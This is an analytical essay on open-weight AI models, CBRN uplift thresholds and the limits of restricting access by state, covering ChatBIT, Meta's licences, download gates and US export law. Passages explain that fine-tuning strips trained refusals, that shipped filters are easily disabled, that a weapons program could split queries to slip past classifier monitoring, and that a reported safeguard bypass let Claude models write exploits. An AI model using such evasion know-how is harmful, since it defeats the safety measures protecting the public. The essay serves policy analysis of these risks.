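# Open-weight AI models and the limits of restricting weapons uplift by state

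## Open weights, weapons uplift and what it takes to restrict by state

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. The American company Meta has released its Llama models this way, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have done the same with theirs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own computers and sell access over the internet.

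Developers and governments worry that capable models could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of the worry concerns lone attackers and small groups, but some concerns national governments and their weapons programs. Some people want safety rules to count only adversaries' programs and exclude those of allies. Open weights complicate that position, because every government can download the same file. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, reportedly adapted one of Meta's Llama models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence forbade, as evidence that such licences are hard to enforce.

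### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are numbers set during training, when a program runs huge quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the predictions. Most organisations cannot afford the computing power for training, but the resulting weights are stored in an ordinary file. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware to run, while others are small enough for a personal device.

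A user of a hosted model sends questions to the provider's computers and gets back only answers, never the weights. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes access as a spectrum, from models used only inside a company to the full release of weights, data and code. Zhang places the important break at the public release of the weights. Until then, a developer can update filters, monitor usage, cancel accounts or switch the system off, but it can do none of this to copies that other people hold after the release. "Open" here means that people can obtain the weights, though a licence may still forbid some uses and the developer may keep the training data private.

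Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of new examples, such as a hospital's discharge letters or an army's field reports. The same procedure can strip out a developer's safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, and this seems to change little of what the model already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive them.

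Undoing an open-weight model's safeguards takes "minimal cost and effort", according to Özcan and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. Teaching a model a specialty it lacks takes more resources, above all good data and people who can prepare it, but still far fewer than training a comparable model from scratch.

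### Uplift and state-program thresholds

Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with a model and what they could do with the best alternative already available. Researchers can measure it with a trial. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading language models and a similar group only ordinary internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks.

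Any uplift figure depends on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. A model's uplift over a fixed baseline like these stays the same however many rivals appear, but its uplift over whatever is public today shrinks with each comparable release. Marginal uplift is what a release adds beyond the models already public.

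Developers use uplift to set thresholds, which are capability levels at which they promise further assessment or stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds concern people with little expertise. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled actors. An article in Time said this focus on individuals leaves state-based threats "dangerously under-examined".

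A state-program threshold is a capability limit based on uplift to a government's weapons program. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has a similar provision for AI systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development. Anthropic recommends that developers of such systems make a strong case that the model does not significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe caused by any of its users, "including those backed by top-tier states". An older version referred to state programs more directly. According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the CBRN work of "moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Neither wording distinguishes allies from adversaries.

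Testing a model against such a threshold is harder than running a trial on novices because developers cannot run trials with foreign weapons programs. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

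### Four requirements of a restriction by state

A state-selective restriction is a rule meant to deny weapons uplift to some states while leaving it to others. Whoever enforces one has to be able to do four things:

- identify the state for which a user works;
- withhold the model, or its dangerous functions, from users who work for the wrong state;
- observe what the admitted users do, since some will have lied and others will pass their access on;
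- revoke access when a breach comes to light, or when a friendly government stops being friendly.

A provider can do all of these, though imperfectly, with a hosted model. It can identify users through their accounts and payments. Google lists user verification among its possible safeguards, and Anthropic has described vetting customers who want looser filters, based on their trustworthiness and the purpose of their work. A competent intelligence service can probably get past such checks with a front company or someone else's account.

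Once a provider knows who is asking, it can easily withhold answers, because users receive only what the provider's computers send. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) allows for reserving a model's full functionality for "trusted parties, partners, and government agencies". If those agencies all belonged to one government and its allies, this would be a restriction by state.

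Hosting helps most with observation, because every question and answer passes through the provider's systems. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for one layer of classifiers, AI models that sort text, to check prompts and answers as they appear, and another to review them afterwards in more depth. Such monitoring can catch a customer who signed up under a false name, but only if their questions are recognizably about weapons. A patient weapons program could split its problem into questions that each seem harmless. A provider that finds misuse can revoke access. xAI's framework provides for cutting off the accounts involved and, in a serious case, shutting down the system until the company has a narrower remedy. Revoking access stops further help, but the user keeps what they have already learned from the model.

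The provider has these powers only while the weights stay secret. A state that steals them is in the same position as one that downloads a public model, so Anthropic's recommendations cover theft as well as ordinary use. The advantage also shrinks over time as open-weight models catch up. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

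Publishing a model's weights lets people use it without going through the provider. Whoever runs a download site can still ask for a name and a country, but this is only a weak form of identification, because the person who downloads the file may not be the person who uses it.

Withholding open weights from a particular state fails outright because the weights can be copied. Özcan and colleagues write that people can download, copy and redistribute them "freely and indefinitely". An adversary's weapons program needs only one copy from one willing or careless holder anywhere in the world, and that copy works as well as the original. The developer might try to hold back only the dangerous functions, by shipping filters with the model or by training it to refuse. Such filters are trivial for anyone with the model to disable, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk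 Management* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges trained refusals much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that many users will lack the skill or the motive to remove them. That offers little protection against a state weapons program.

The reliable way to keep weights from an adversary is not to publish them. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise restrictions on public release as one of the strongest safeguards. But withholding the weights also keeps them from allies, unless the developer shares them privately, in which case the model is no longer open-weight.

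Developers cannot observe how people use an open-weight model because it runs offline, on the user's own machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the loss of any central point from which a developer could see how people use, adapt or pass on the model. Developers can still look for indirect signs by studying abuse of similar hosted models, watching the altered versions that people post in public, or building in watermarks and fingerprints, which help trace a model's output or its descendants. A weapons laboratory that runs the model on disconnected computers and publishes nothing gives outsiders none of these signs.

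A developer cannot revoke access to weights it has already released. It can take down its own download page and release a safer successor, but the old copies will keep working. Supporters of open release accept this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Meta, Microsoft and more than twenty other organisations also signed, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". The signatories argue that defenders need capable models too and that prohibition would be the wrong response, but they do not suggest that anyone could take a model back from a particular user. A hosted provider that misjudges a customer can cut off access the next day, whereas a developer who publishes weights has to decide beforehand about every state that might ever want them.

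### The claim under test

From these failures it seems a short way to a conclusion about thresholds. The argument runs:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every state can obtain them.
2. So no restriction can deny the model's weapons uplift to adversaries while leaving it to allies.
3. So a threshold that governs the release of such a model must count uplift to all states' programs alike.

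The opening premise is about the movement of files. The second line follows only if whoever controls the file controls the uplift, which depends on whether a government can still withhold chips, materials or expertise. The third line shifts from what anyone can enforce to what a threshold should count.

People who call open weights "neutral" between states may mean any of three things. Equal access means that every state can obtain the same model. Equal weighting, or strict neutrality, means that uplift to any state's program counts equally toward a threshold, whether the state is an ally or an adversary. Equal effect means that every state gains the same amount from the model.

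A little notation keeps them apart. Suppose that a threshold works by adding up the uplift a release gives to each state's weapons program, and that the developer must hold the model back if the total D passes some limit:

D = w₁a₁u₁ + w₂a₂u₂ + …, with one term for each state.

Here *a* is 1 if the state can get the model and 0 if it cannot, *u is* the uplift its program would gain from the model, and *w* is the weight of that gain in the threshold. No developer calculates its thresholds this way, and the sum is used only to separate the quantities. Equal access means every *a* is 1, equal weighting means every *w* is the same, and equal effect means every *u* is the same.

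The value of *a* depends on how the model is distributed, and publishing the weights changes it. The value of *u* depends on the state's laboratories, specialists and computers, and on what it could already do without the model. The people who write the threshold choose *w*, and their choice reflects their own position. According to Hedlin, most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, and people writing a threshold in Beijing would have different allies and adversaries from people writing one in Washington.

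In a hypothetical case, an ally and an adversary can both download a model that would give the ally's weapons program 2 units of uplift and the adversary's 5. The limit for release is 6. If the threshold counts only the adversary's uplift, the total is 5 and the release can go ahead. If it is strictly neutral and counts both states' uplift equally, the total is 7 and the release is blocked. The states' access and uplift are the same in both calculations, so the verdicts differ only because of the choice about whether to count the ally's uplift.

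## What PLA-linked researchers did with Llama and how Meta responded

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, two of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had turned one of Meta's Llama models into a military question-answering system called ChatBIT. The report, Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, drew on a Chinese journal article. It quoted Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, who called this the first substantial evidence that PLA experts were systematically trying to use open models for military purposes. Cheung's own study, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), came out the same day. Much of the later commentary on ChatBIT relies on these two accounts, which both depend on the same seven-page article.

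### How the researchers built ChatBIT

The article, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of its six authors work at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, work at institutes of the Academy of Military Science. The grant listed for the work came from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

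Cheung credits ChatBIT to the academy's researchers, but it looks more like a university project that they joined. In September 2023 a group from the Beijing Institute of Technology published *Evaluation on ChatGPT for Chinese Language Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which ended with a progress report on "our ChatBIT". Neither of the academy's researchers was among its authors.

ChatBIT is meant for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news, websites and published research. Zhang and colleagues wanted a specialised model because general ones invented too many facts for military analysts to use directly. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Cheung also mentions Chinese researchers building training data from classified documents,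 but cites a paper on policing for this.

According to Cheung, the researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input, *x*, by large grids of weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in such a grid, *W*. With LoRA, the researchers leave *W* as it is and train two much thinner grids, *A* and *B*, whose product works as a correction:

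output = Wx + BAx

In a Llama model with 13 billion weights, a typical grid has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. Suppose *A* has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, and *B* has 5,120 rows and 8 columns. Together they have about 82,000 numbers, or about 0.3% as many as the full grid. Training them takes far less memory than training the whole grid, and the model keeps nearly everything it learned before. The 8 is only an example, but values this small are common.

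Such work is cheap. The academic group LMSYS made a general-purpose chatbot, Vicuna-13B, by fine-tuning the first LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023) puts the cost of training at around $300. ChatBIT's makers started from a model of the same size, so their computing bill was probably small too.

### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B on military questions using BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how much the wording of a model's answer overlaps with that of a reference answer. BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers. ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna by 2.4 points on BLEU, 3.2 on ROUGE-1,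 2.3 on ROUGE-2 and 1.6 on ROUGE-L.

The authors conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information. Their measures cannot show that, because an answer that copies the reference sentence but gets the date wrong will outscore a correct answer in different words. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogues will also pick up their phrasing, which alone could raise its scores two or three points above a general chatbot's.

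Cheung describes two of the test questions. One was about the United States Army Research Laboratory. ChatBIT gave a detailed and correct account of its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. The other was about the relationship between two Chinese metrics for evaluating weapons systems, and Vicuna's answer was superficial. These examples are better evidence of useful knowledge than the overlap scores, but there are only two, and ChatBIT's makers chose which ones to publish.

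Many reports credited ChatBIT with a much better result. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model*, for instance, put its performance at about 90% of that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The figure originally described Vicuna, which LMSYS said in March 2023 had reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge. LMSYS called this "a fun and non-scientific evaluation". Pomfret and Pang then described ChatBIT as outperforming models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. This made GPT-4 the point of comparison instead of the judge, and other outlets later applied the figure to ChatBIT itself.

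### Which Llama, and when

The researchers almost certainly used the first LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, rather than Llama 2, which followed in July. Both came in a 13-billion-parameter version, and sources disagree about which one the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but say that Meta released it in February 2023. Cheung also names Llama 2, but describes a model that Meta introduced in early 2023 and trained on one trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which matches the first LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", with the capitals that Meta used for the first model and later dropped.

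Sources also give different dates for the article. Pomfret and Pang date it to June 2024, as does Haver (2025) in *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future. Cheung's reference reads "March 2024. 3". The article appeared in the journal's third issue of the year, so Cheung may have mistaken the issue number for a month. June is more likely. By then the base model was sixteen months old, and Meta had released two newer generations.

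### Jamming, simulated forces and patents

Cheung found two further military studies that used Llama 2. In the first, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned maker of military aircraft, studied self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft sends out radio signals to disrupt an enemy's radar. They combined Llama 2 with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards through trial and error in a simulation. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and the agent responded from moment to moment to the enemy's actions.

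In one simulation, this combination raised the reward scores by about 25–31%. The agent jammed more successfully and wasted fewer actions. However, the researchers designed the reward score, so a 30% gain does not mean that 30% more aircraft would survive. The result also does not show whether another language model could have contributed as much as Llama did.

The second study came from an institute of China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), an arms manufacturer under American sanctions. Researchers there explored using Llama 2, including the version with 70 billion weights, to control computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles that soldiers face in training exercises. The model would take in data on terrain and threats, make decisions for these forces and write varied scripts for their behaviour. Cheung thinks this could make PLA training more realistic but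 reports no measured improvement.

Haver shows that Llama also appears in PLA patent applications from late 2024. In one, Geng Guotong, a co-author of the ChatBIT article, and colleagues proposed a system that would turn English-language websites into short news briefs in Chinese. They named Llama as a possible base, alongside several Chinese models. Engineers at the National University of Defense Technology repeatedly referred to the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Code Llama in a plan for processing satellite images.

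Some patent applications also mention hosted models. In one, the academy's War Research Institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to help fine-tune a model for sorting news events into datasets. Hosting may therefore not have kept the PLA out either, though a patent application can describe a tool that the applicants never used. If they did use it, OpenAI could have closed the institute's account, but Meta had no equivalent way to cut off Llama users.

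### What the evidence does not show

None of this shows that the PLA has put a Llama-based system into service. Zhang and colleagues wrote of applying ChatBIT to intelligence analysis and later exploring its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone was using it, according to Pomfret and Pang. Haver searched Chinese military procurement records and found three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying, or trying to buy, generative AI for intelligence work. None involved Llama by name. Haver also warns that people who build or sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

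There is also no evidence that Llama helped China with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The studies deal with intelligence reports, radar jamming, simulated troops and satellite images. They matter for conventional military power, but the thresholds described in the previous section concern a different kind of help. Published articles cannot rule out such help, because a weapons laboratory would be unlikely to publish its results.

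The researchers did not measure uplift, even for intelligence work. By June 2024 the PLA could also use Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen, but the researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna, another chatbot built on the same American base. The case shows that researchers at a PLA academy obtained the weights, altered them for a military purpose that Meta's terms prohibited, and published the result under their own names, but how much the PLA gained is unknown.

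### Meta's first response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The policy banned uses connected with "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but the Reuters reporters, Pomfret and Pang, noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce it on a public model.

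The other answer came from a Meta spokesperson, quoted in Dawn's fuller copy of the report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The spokesperson called the alleged role of one "outdated" American model "irrelevant" when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. A longer version of the statement, in Fortune's *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), adds that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American ones, or faster.

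Meta's two answers are compatible, since a breach of the licence can be real and still harmless. Montgomery defended the licence, while the spokesperson defended open release itself, with an argument that would hold even if nobody obeyed the licence. The strength of that argument depends on what Chinese developers could already offer the PLA, and China's total spending is weak evidence of that.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, calling their 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The small dataset suggests that ChatBIT gained only a narrow specialty, but it is a poor measure of the finished model's abilities because Meta had already trained the base model on a trillion tokens.

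### The exception for the United States and its allies

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Microsoft. Clegg wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents, and that Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

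This was an exception to the acceptable use policy, which otherwise stayed in force. According to a syndicated report carried by NDTV, a Meta spokesperson confirmed at the same time that similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, could use the models too. Israel was not on the list. The report also said that Meta would have no say in how the American agencies used Llama.

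In September 2025 Meta extended the permission to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and European Union institutions. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced this in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* and said the company would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". Kaplan did not name Poland or Spain, which belong to both NATO and the EU.

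Meta had very probably prepared the exception before the Reuters story appeared, although it looked like a reply. On 30 October, two days before the story, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government" (transcript of Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). He did not mention defence in that remark. Clegg's post is a stronger hint, because it describes Lockheed Martin as having already built Llama into its AI tools.

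Meyer thinks Meta's announcement was unlikely to be a reaction to the Reuters story, since Meta could hardly have lined up fourteen companies in a couple of days. Meta had somewhat longer than that, because it answered Reuters' questions before the story ran, but a few extra days would hardly have been enough. The story may still have influenced when Meta made the announcement and how much it talked about China. Meyer thinks the kind of hostility the story provoked in Washington was part of Meta's motive.

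### Permission and capability

Until November 2024, Meta's terms prohibited both the American and Chinese armed forces from using Llama for military purposes, though both could download it. Meta then made an exception for the American armed forces, but the Chinese armed forces could still download the model.

| User | Could obtain the weights | Military use before November 2024 | From November 2024 | From September 2025 |
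|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies and contractors | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Yes | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| PLA | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the sum from the previous section, the access term *a* stayed at 1 for every row of this table. Meta decided who had permission, but permission is not a term in the sum.

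Licence terms still affect companies that have reasons to follow them. A company like Lockheed Martin has lawyers, government contracts and a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to build a product on software whose licence forbids the purpose. Meta's old ban on military use may therefore have restricted American contractors more than the PLA. Lifting it probably increased what the US could do with Llama without reducing what China could do.

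Kaplan argues for giving Llama to allied governments because they can download the model, run it without sending sensitive data to an outside provider, fine-tune it on their own secrets and install it on devices in the field. These same properties make it impossible to reserve Llama for allies, since an institute in Beijing can use the model in all the same ways.

Meta's partners can be more selective than Meta because they can refuse their services to anyone. Amazon and Microsoft host Llama for governments on secure cloud systems, and other companies adapt it to particular tasks. The clearest case is Defense Llama, which Scale AI built by training a Llama model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies aligned with those of the United States. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national AI models, describes Defense Llama and ChatBIT as similar adaptations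 of Llama models. Scale AI can offer Defense Llama only within American government systems because it never published the weights of its version, though anyone can still obtain the underlying Llama model.

### Critics and defenders

Cheung calls licence terms like Meta's "paper tigers" and sees ChatBIT as proof that releasing technology on trust does not work. The evidence supports this view on enforcement. It gives weaker support to the same study's claim that the Llama-based tools "are improving" China's defence capabilities, because the cases are experiments and proposals.

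Other critics object to military use by any side. Zena Assaad of the Australian National University argued in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (Assaad, 2024) that the exception appears to contravene Meta's own policy and poses a moral dilemma for everyone who uses the models. Meta wrote the policy and can waive it, so the objection is moral rather than legal. A commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, treats ChatBIT as a sign that international discussions of AI give too little attention to military uses of open models, especially in Asia (RSIS, 2025).

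Clegg defended open release as a way for the United States to win a competition over standards. He argued that a global standard for open models would emerge whether or not America took part, and that it was better for the world to build on American models than on Chinese ones. This is a coherent reason to publish weights, but it depends on the models spreading everywhere. The advantage would have to come from American influence over the tools and habits that develop around Llama rather than from keeping Llama away from rivals.

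Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, said the story demonstrated the need for the ENFORCE Act, a bill to extend export controls to AI. William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar" because Chinese and American scientists already worked together too closely.

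## Download gates, licence terms and export law

Michael McCaul wanted export law to succeed where Meta's licence had failed. Export controls have a government behind them rather than a company, but like licences, they work by threatening people with consequences and don't change the model file. A developer can also require people to fill in a form before downloading a model, and decide which requests to approve.

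### Download gates and mirrors

A download gate requires people to identify themselves before they can download a model's weights. On Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, developers can require people to request access to a model, then approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta's form for Llama models collects each applicant's name, date of birth, country and employer, along with their apparent location based on their internet connection. Meta can then reject requests from particular countries.

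An applicant's answers on a download form are weak evidence of whom they work for. They can invent an employer, and a virtual private network can make a computer in Beijing appear to be in Toronto. A stricter developer could demand identity documents, which would stop more impostors. But the gate controls only downloads from the developer, and any approved applicant can pass their copy to someone who was never checked.

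Meta tried a strict gate with the first LLaMA. When it announced the model on 24 February 2023, it invited applications from academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories, judged them case by case, and limited use to non-commercial research. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that carried the weights or tools for fetching them, but copies kept circulating. The leaker had presumably passed Meta's check or knew someone who had, so closer screening of Chinese applicants would not have helped.

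ChatBIT's developers almost certainly started from one of these gated models. It is unclear how they got it, but they could easily have done so by applying as university researchers, downloading the leaked copy, or finding a copy reposted elsewhere.

With Llama 2, Meta began letting anyone share copies of the model as long as they included the licence text. Mirror sites, which host the same files, have not had to depend on leaks since then. ModelScope, a Chinese model library run by Alibaba, offers Llama models, and other groups have posted copies on Hugging Face that users can download without filling in a form.

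Altered versions spread in the same way. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, in August 2026, it supplied compressed versions at once, and the company Unsloth was preparing its own, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Compression stores each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two shrinks the model from 60 gigabytes to about 15, usually with a modest loss of quality. In one Hugging Face demonstration, Muse Glimmer searches the site for a compressed copy of itself, downloads it and starts it on a local machine. A site could block exact copies of a model by comparing digital fingerprints, but compression and fine-tuning both change the fingerprint.

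LMSYS, the academic group behind Vicuna, tried to respect Meta's first download gate. It published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to LLaMA's weights to get a working model. This kept Vicuna from anyone without LLaMA, but by then LLaMA was available as a torrent.

A download gate shows each applicant the licence terms and gives the developer a list of names, which could help if an approved company later breaks those terms.

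### What a licensor can do

Llama's ban on military and nuclear uses is part of a contract that users accept when they download the model. If a user breaks it, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. If the user refuses, Meta has to go to court, and the licence names the courts of California.

A lawsuit against a foreign military would face obstacles at every stage. Meta would first have to learn of the breach, which it could do with ChatBIT because the researchers published an article. The American statute on sovereign immunity presumes that foreign states are immune from suit but makes an exception for commercial activity, and Meta could argue that accepting a software licence is commercial. Even if Meta won, it would gain little, because the same statute protects a foreign military's property from seizure. Meta could sue in China instead, but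 a Chinese court would then have to restrain the country's own armed forces.

Meta would also have to show that it had an enforceable right. Someone who downloaded the weights from a torrent may never have agreed to a contract. Meta would then have to rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, which are produced by a training program rather than a human author. Even if Meta won, the court would be ordering the deletion of files on computers that Meta cannot inspect. Meta called ChatBIT's use of Llama unauthorised, but there is no sign that it sued anyone.

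The same terms have force against a company with offices, customers and a bank account in a country that enforces American judgments. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to companies based in the European Union. For those models, the licence was a more effective barrier to European firms, such as a German carmaker, than to a PLA institute, which could ignore it.

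Hugging Face lists Muse Glimmer's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no limit on who may use a work or for what purpose, so it has no equivalent of Llama's ban on military and nuclear use. Users who pass the model on must include the licence, keep its notices and mark any files they have changed. Anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent permissions that the licence granted for it. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so Meta has no formal power to withdraw it from a user whose purposes it dislikes.

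A company can publish usage guidelines alongside an Apache licence, but they don't bind users who haven't separately agreed to them. Someone who gets Muse Glimmer from a third party has it under the Apache licence. The PLA and Lockheed Martin are therefore in the same legal position. This changes little for the PLA in practice, but American and allied contractors don't have to work out whether an exception like Llama's covers them.

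### Export law and published technology

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). The most relevant American rules here are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They bind people who never agreed to them, and wilful violation is a crime. They also treat states differently by design, because whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

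However, the regulations do not cover published technology or software. Something counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free access to information.

In December 2020 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Institute of Technology, where three of ChatBIT's six authors work, on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Meta would probably have needed a licence to send the institute a model's weights privately. Because of the exclusion, it needed none to post a model for the whole world, including the institute. A developer who screened applicants by country would have a weaker claim to have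 published its model, and so would be more exposed to export law than one who screened nobody.

Under a separate rule, Americans still need permission to assist certain foreign weapons programs through their work, so a consultant who fine-tuned a public model for such a program could break the law even though anyone can download the weights. The nuclear part of the rule exempts a list of friendly countries, including Britain and France, while the part on chemical and biological weapons applies worldwide. American law therefore already favors some allies on nuclear weapons but treats all countries alike on chemical and biological weapons.

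BIS can narrow the exclusion for published material, as it did for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Those files remain subject to export controls even after someone posts them online. BIS could treat weights the same way. That would make it an offence for an American to post them without a licence, but it would not recover copies already downloaded.

In January 2025 BIS came closer than before to restricting weights by state. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight AI models" (Akin Gump, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, 2025). The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations in total. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* describes the aim as keeping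 advanced chips and models from countries of concern, including China, while giving low-risk countries and vetted companies access.

BIS exempted open-weight models of any size. It reasoned that the economic and social benefits of letting people publish such weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA, another agency in the same department, had warned that rival states could use American open models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, "perhaps substantially", but it also expected open weights to strengthen cooperation with allies.

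The control on closed weights never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, a company that published model weights in mid-2026 faced no American export control specifically on such weights.

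### The order against Anthropic

Hosted models came under export control first. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mayer Brown cites reports that another American company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

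Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A billing address shows where a customer pays from, and a company account may cover thousands of employees of many nationalities. As the first section described, a hosted provider can identify its users, though imperfectly. Anthropic held the weights, saw every request and could refuse any of them, but it still could not carry out the order that evening by blocking only foreign users.

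The order was also oddly broad for a restriction by state. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to every foreigner, so a British hospital fell under the same ban as a Russian intelligence officer. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

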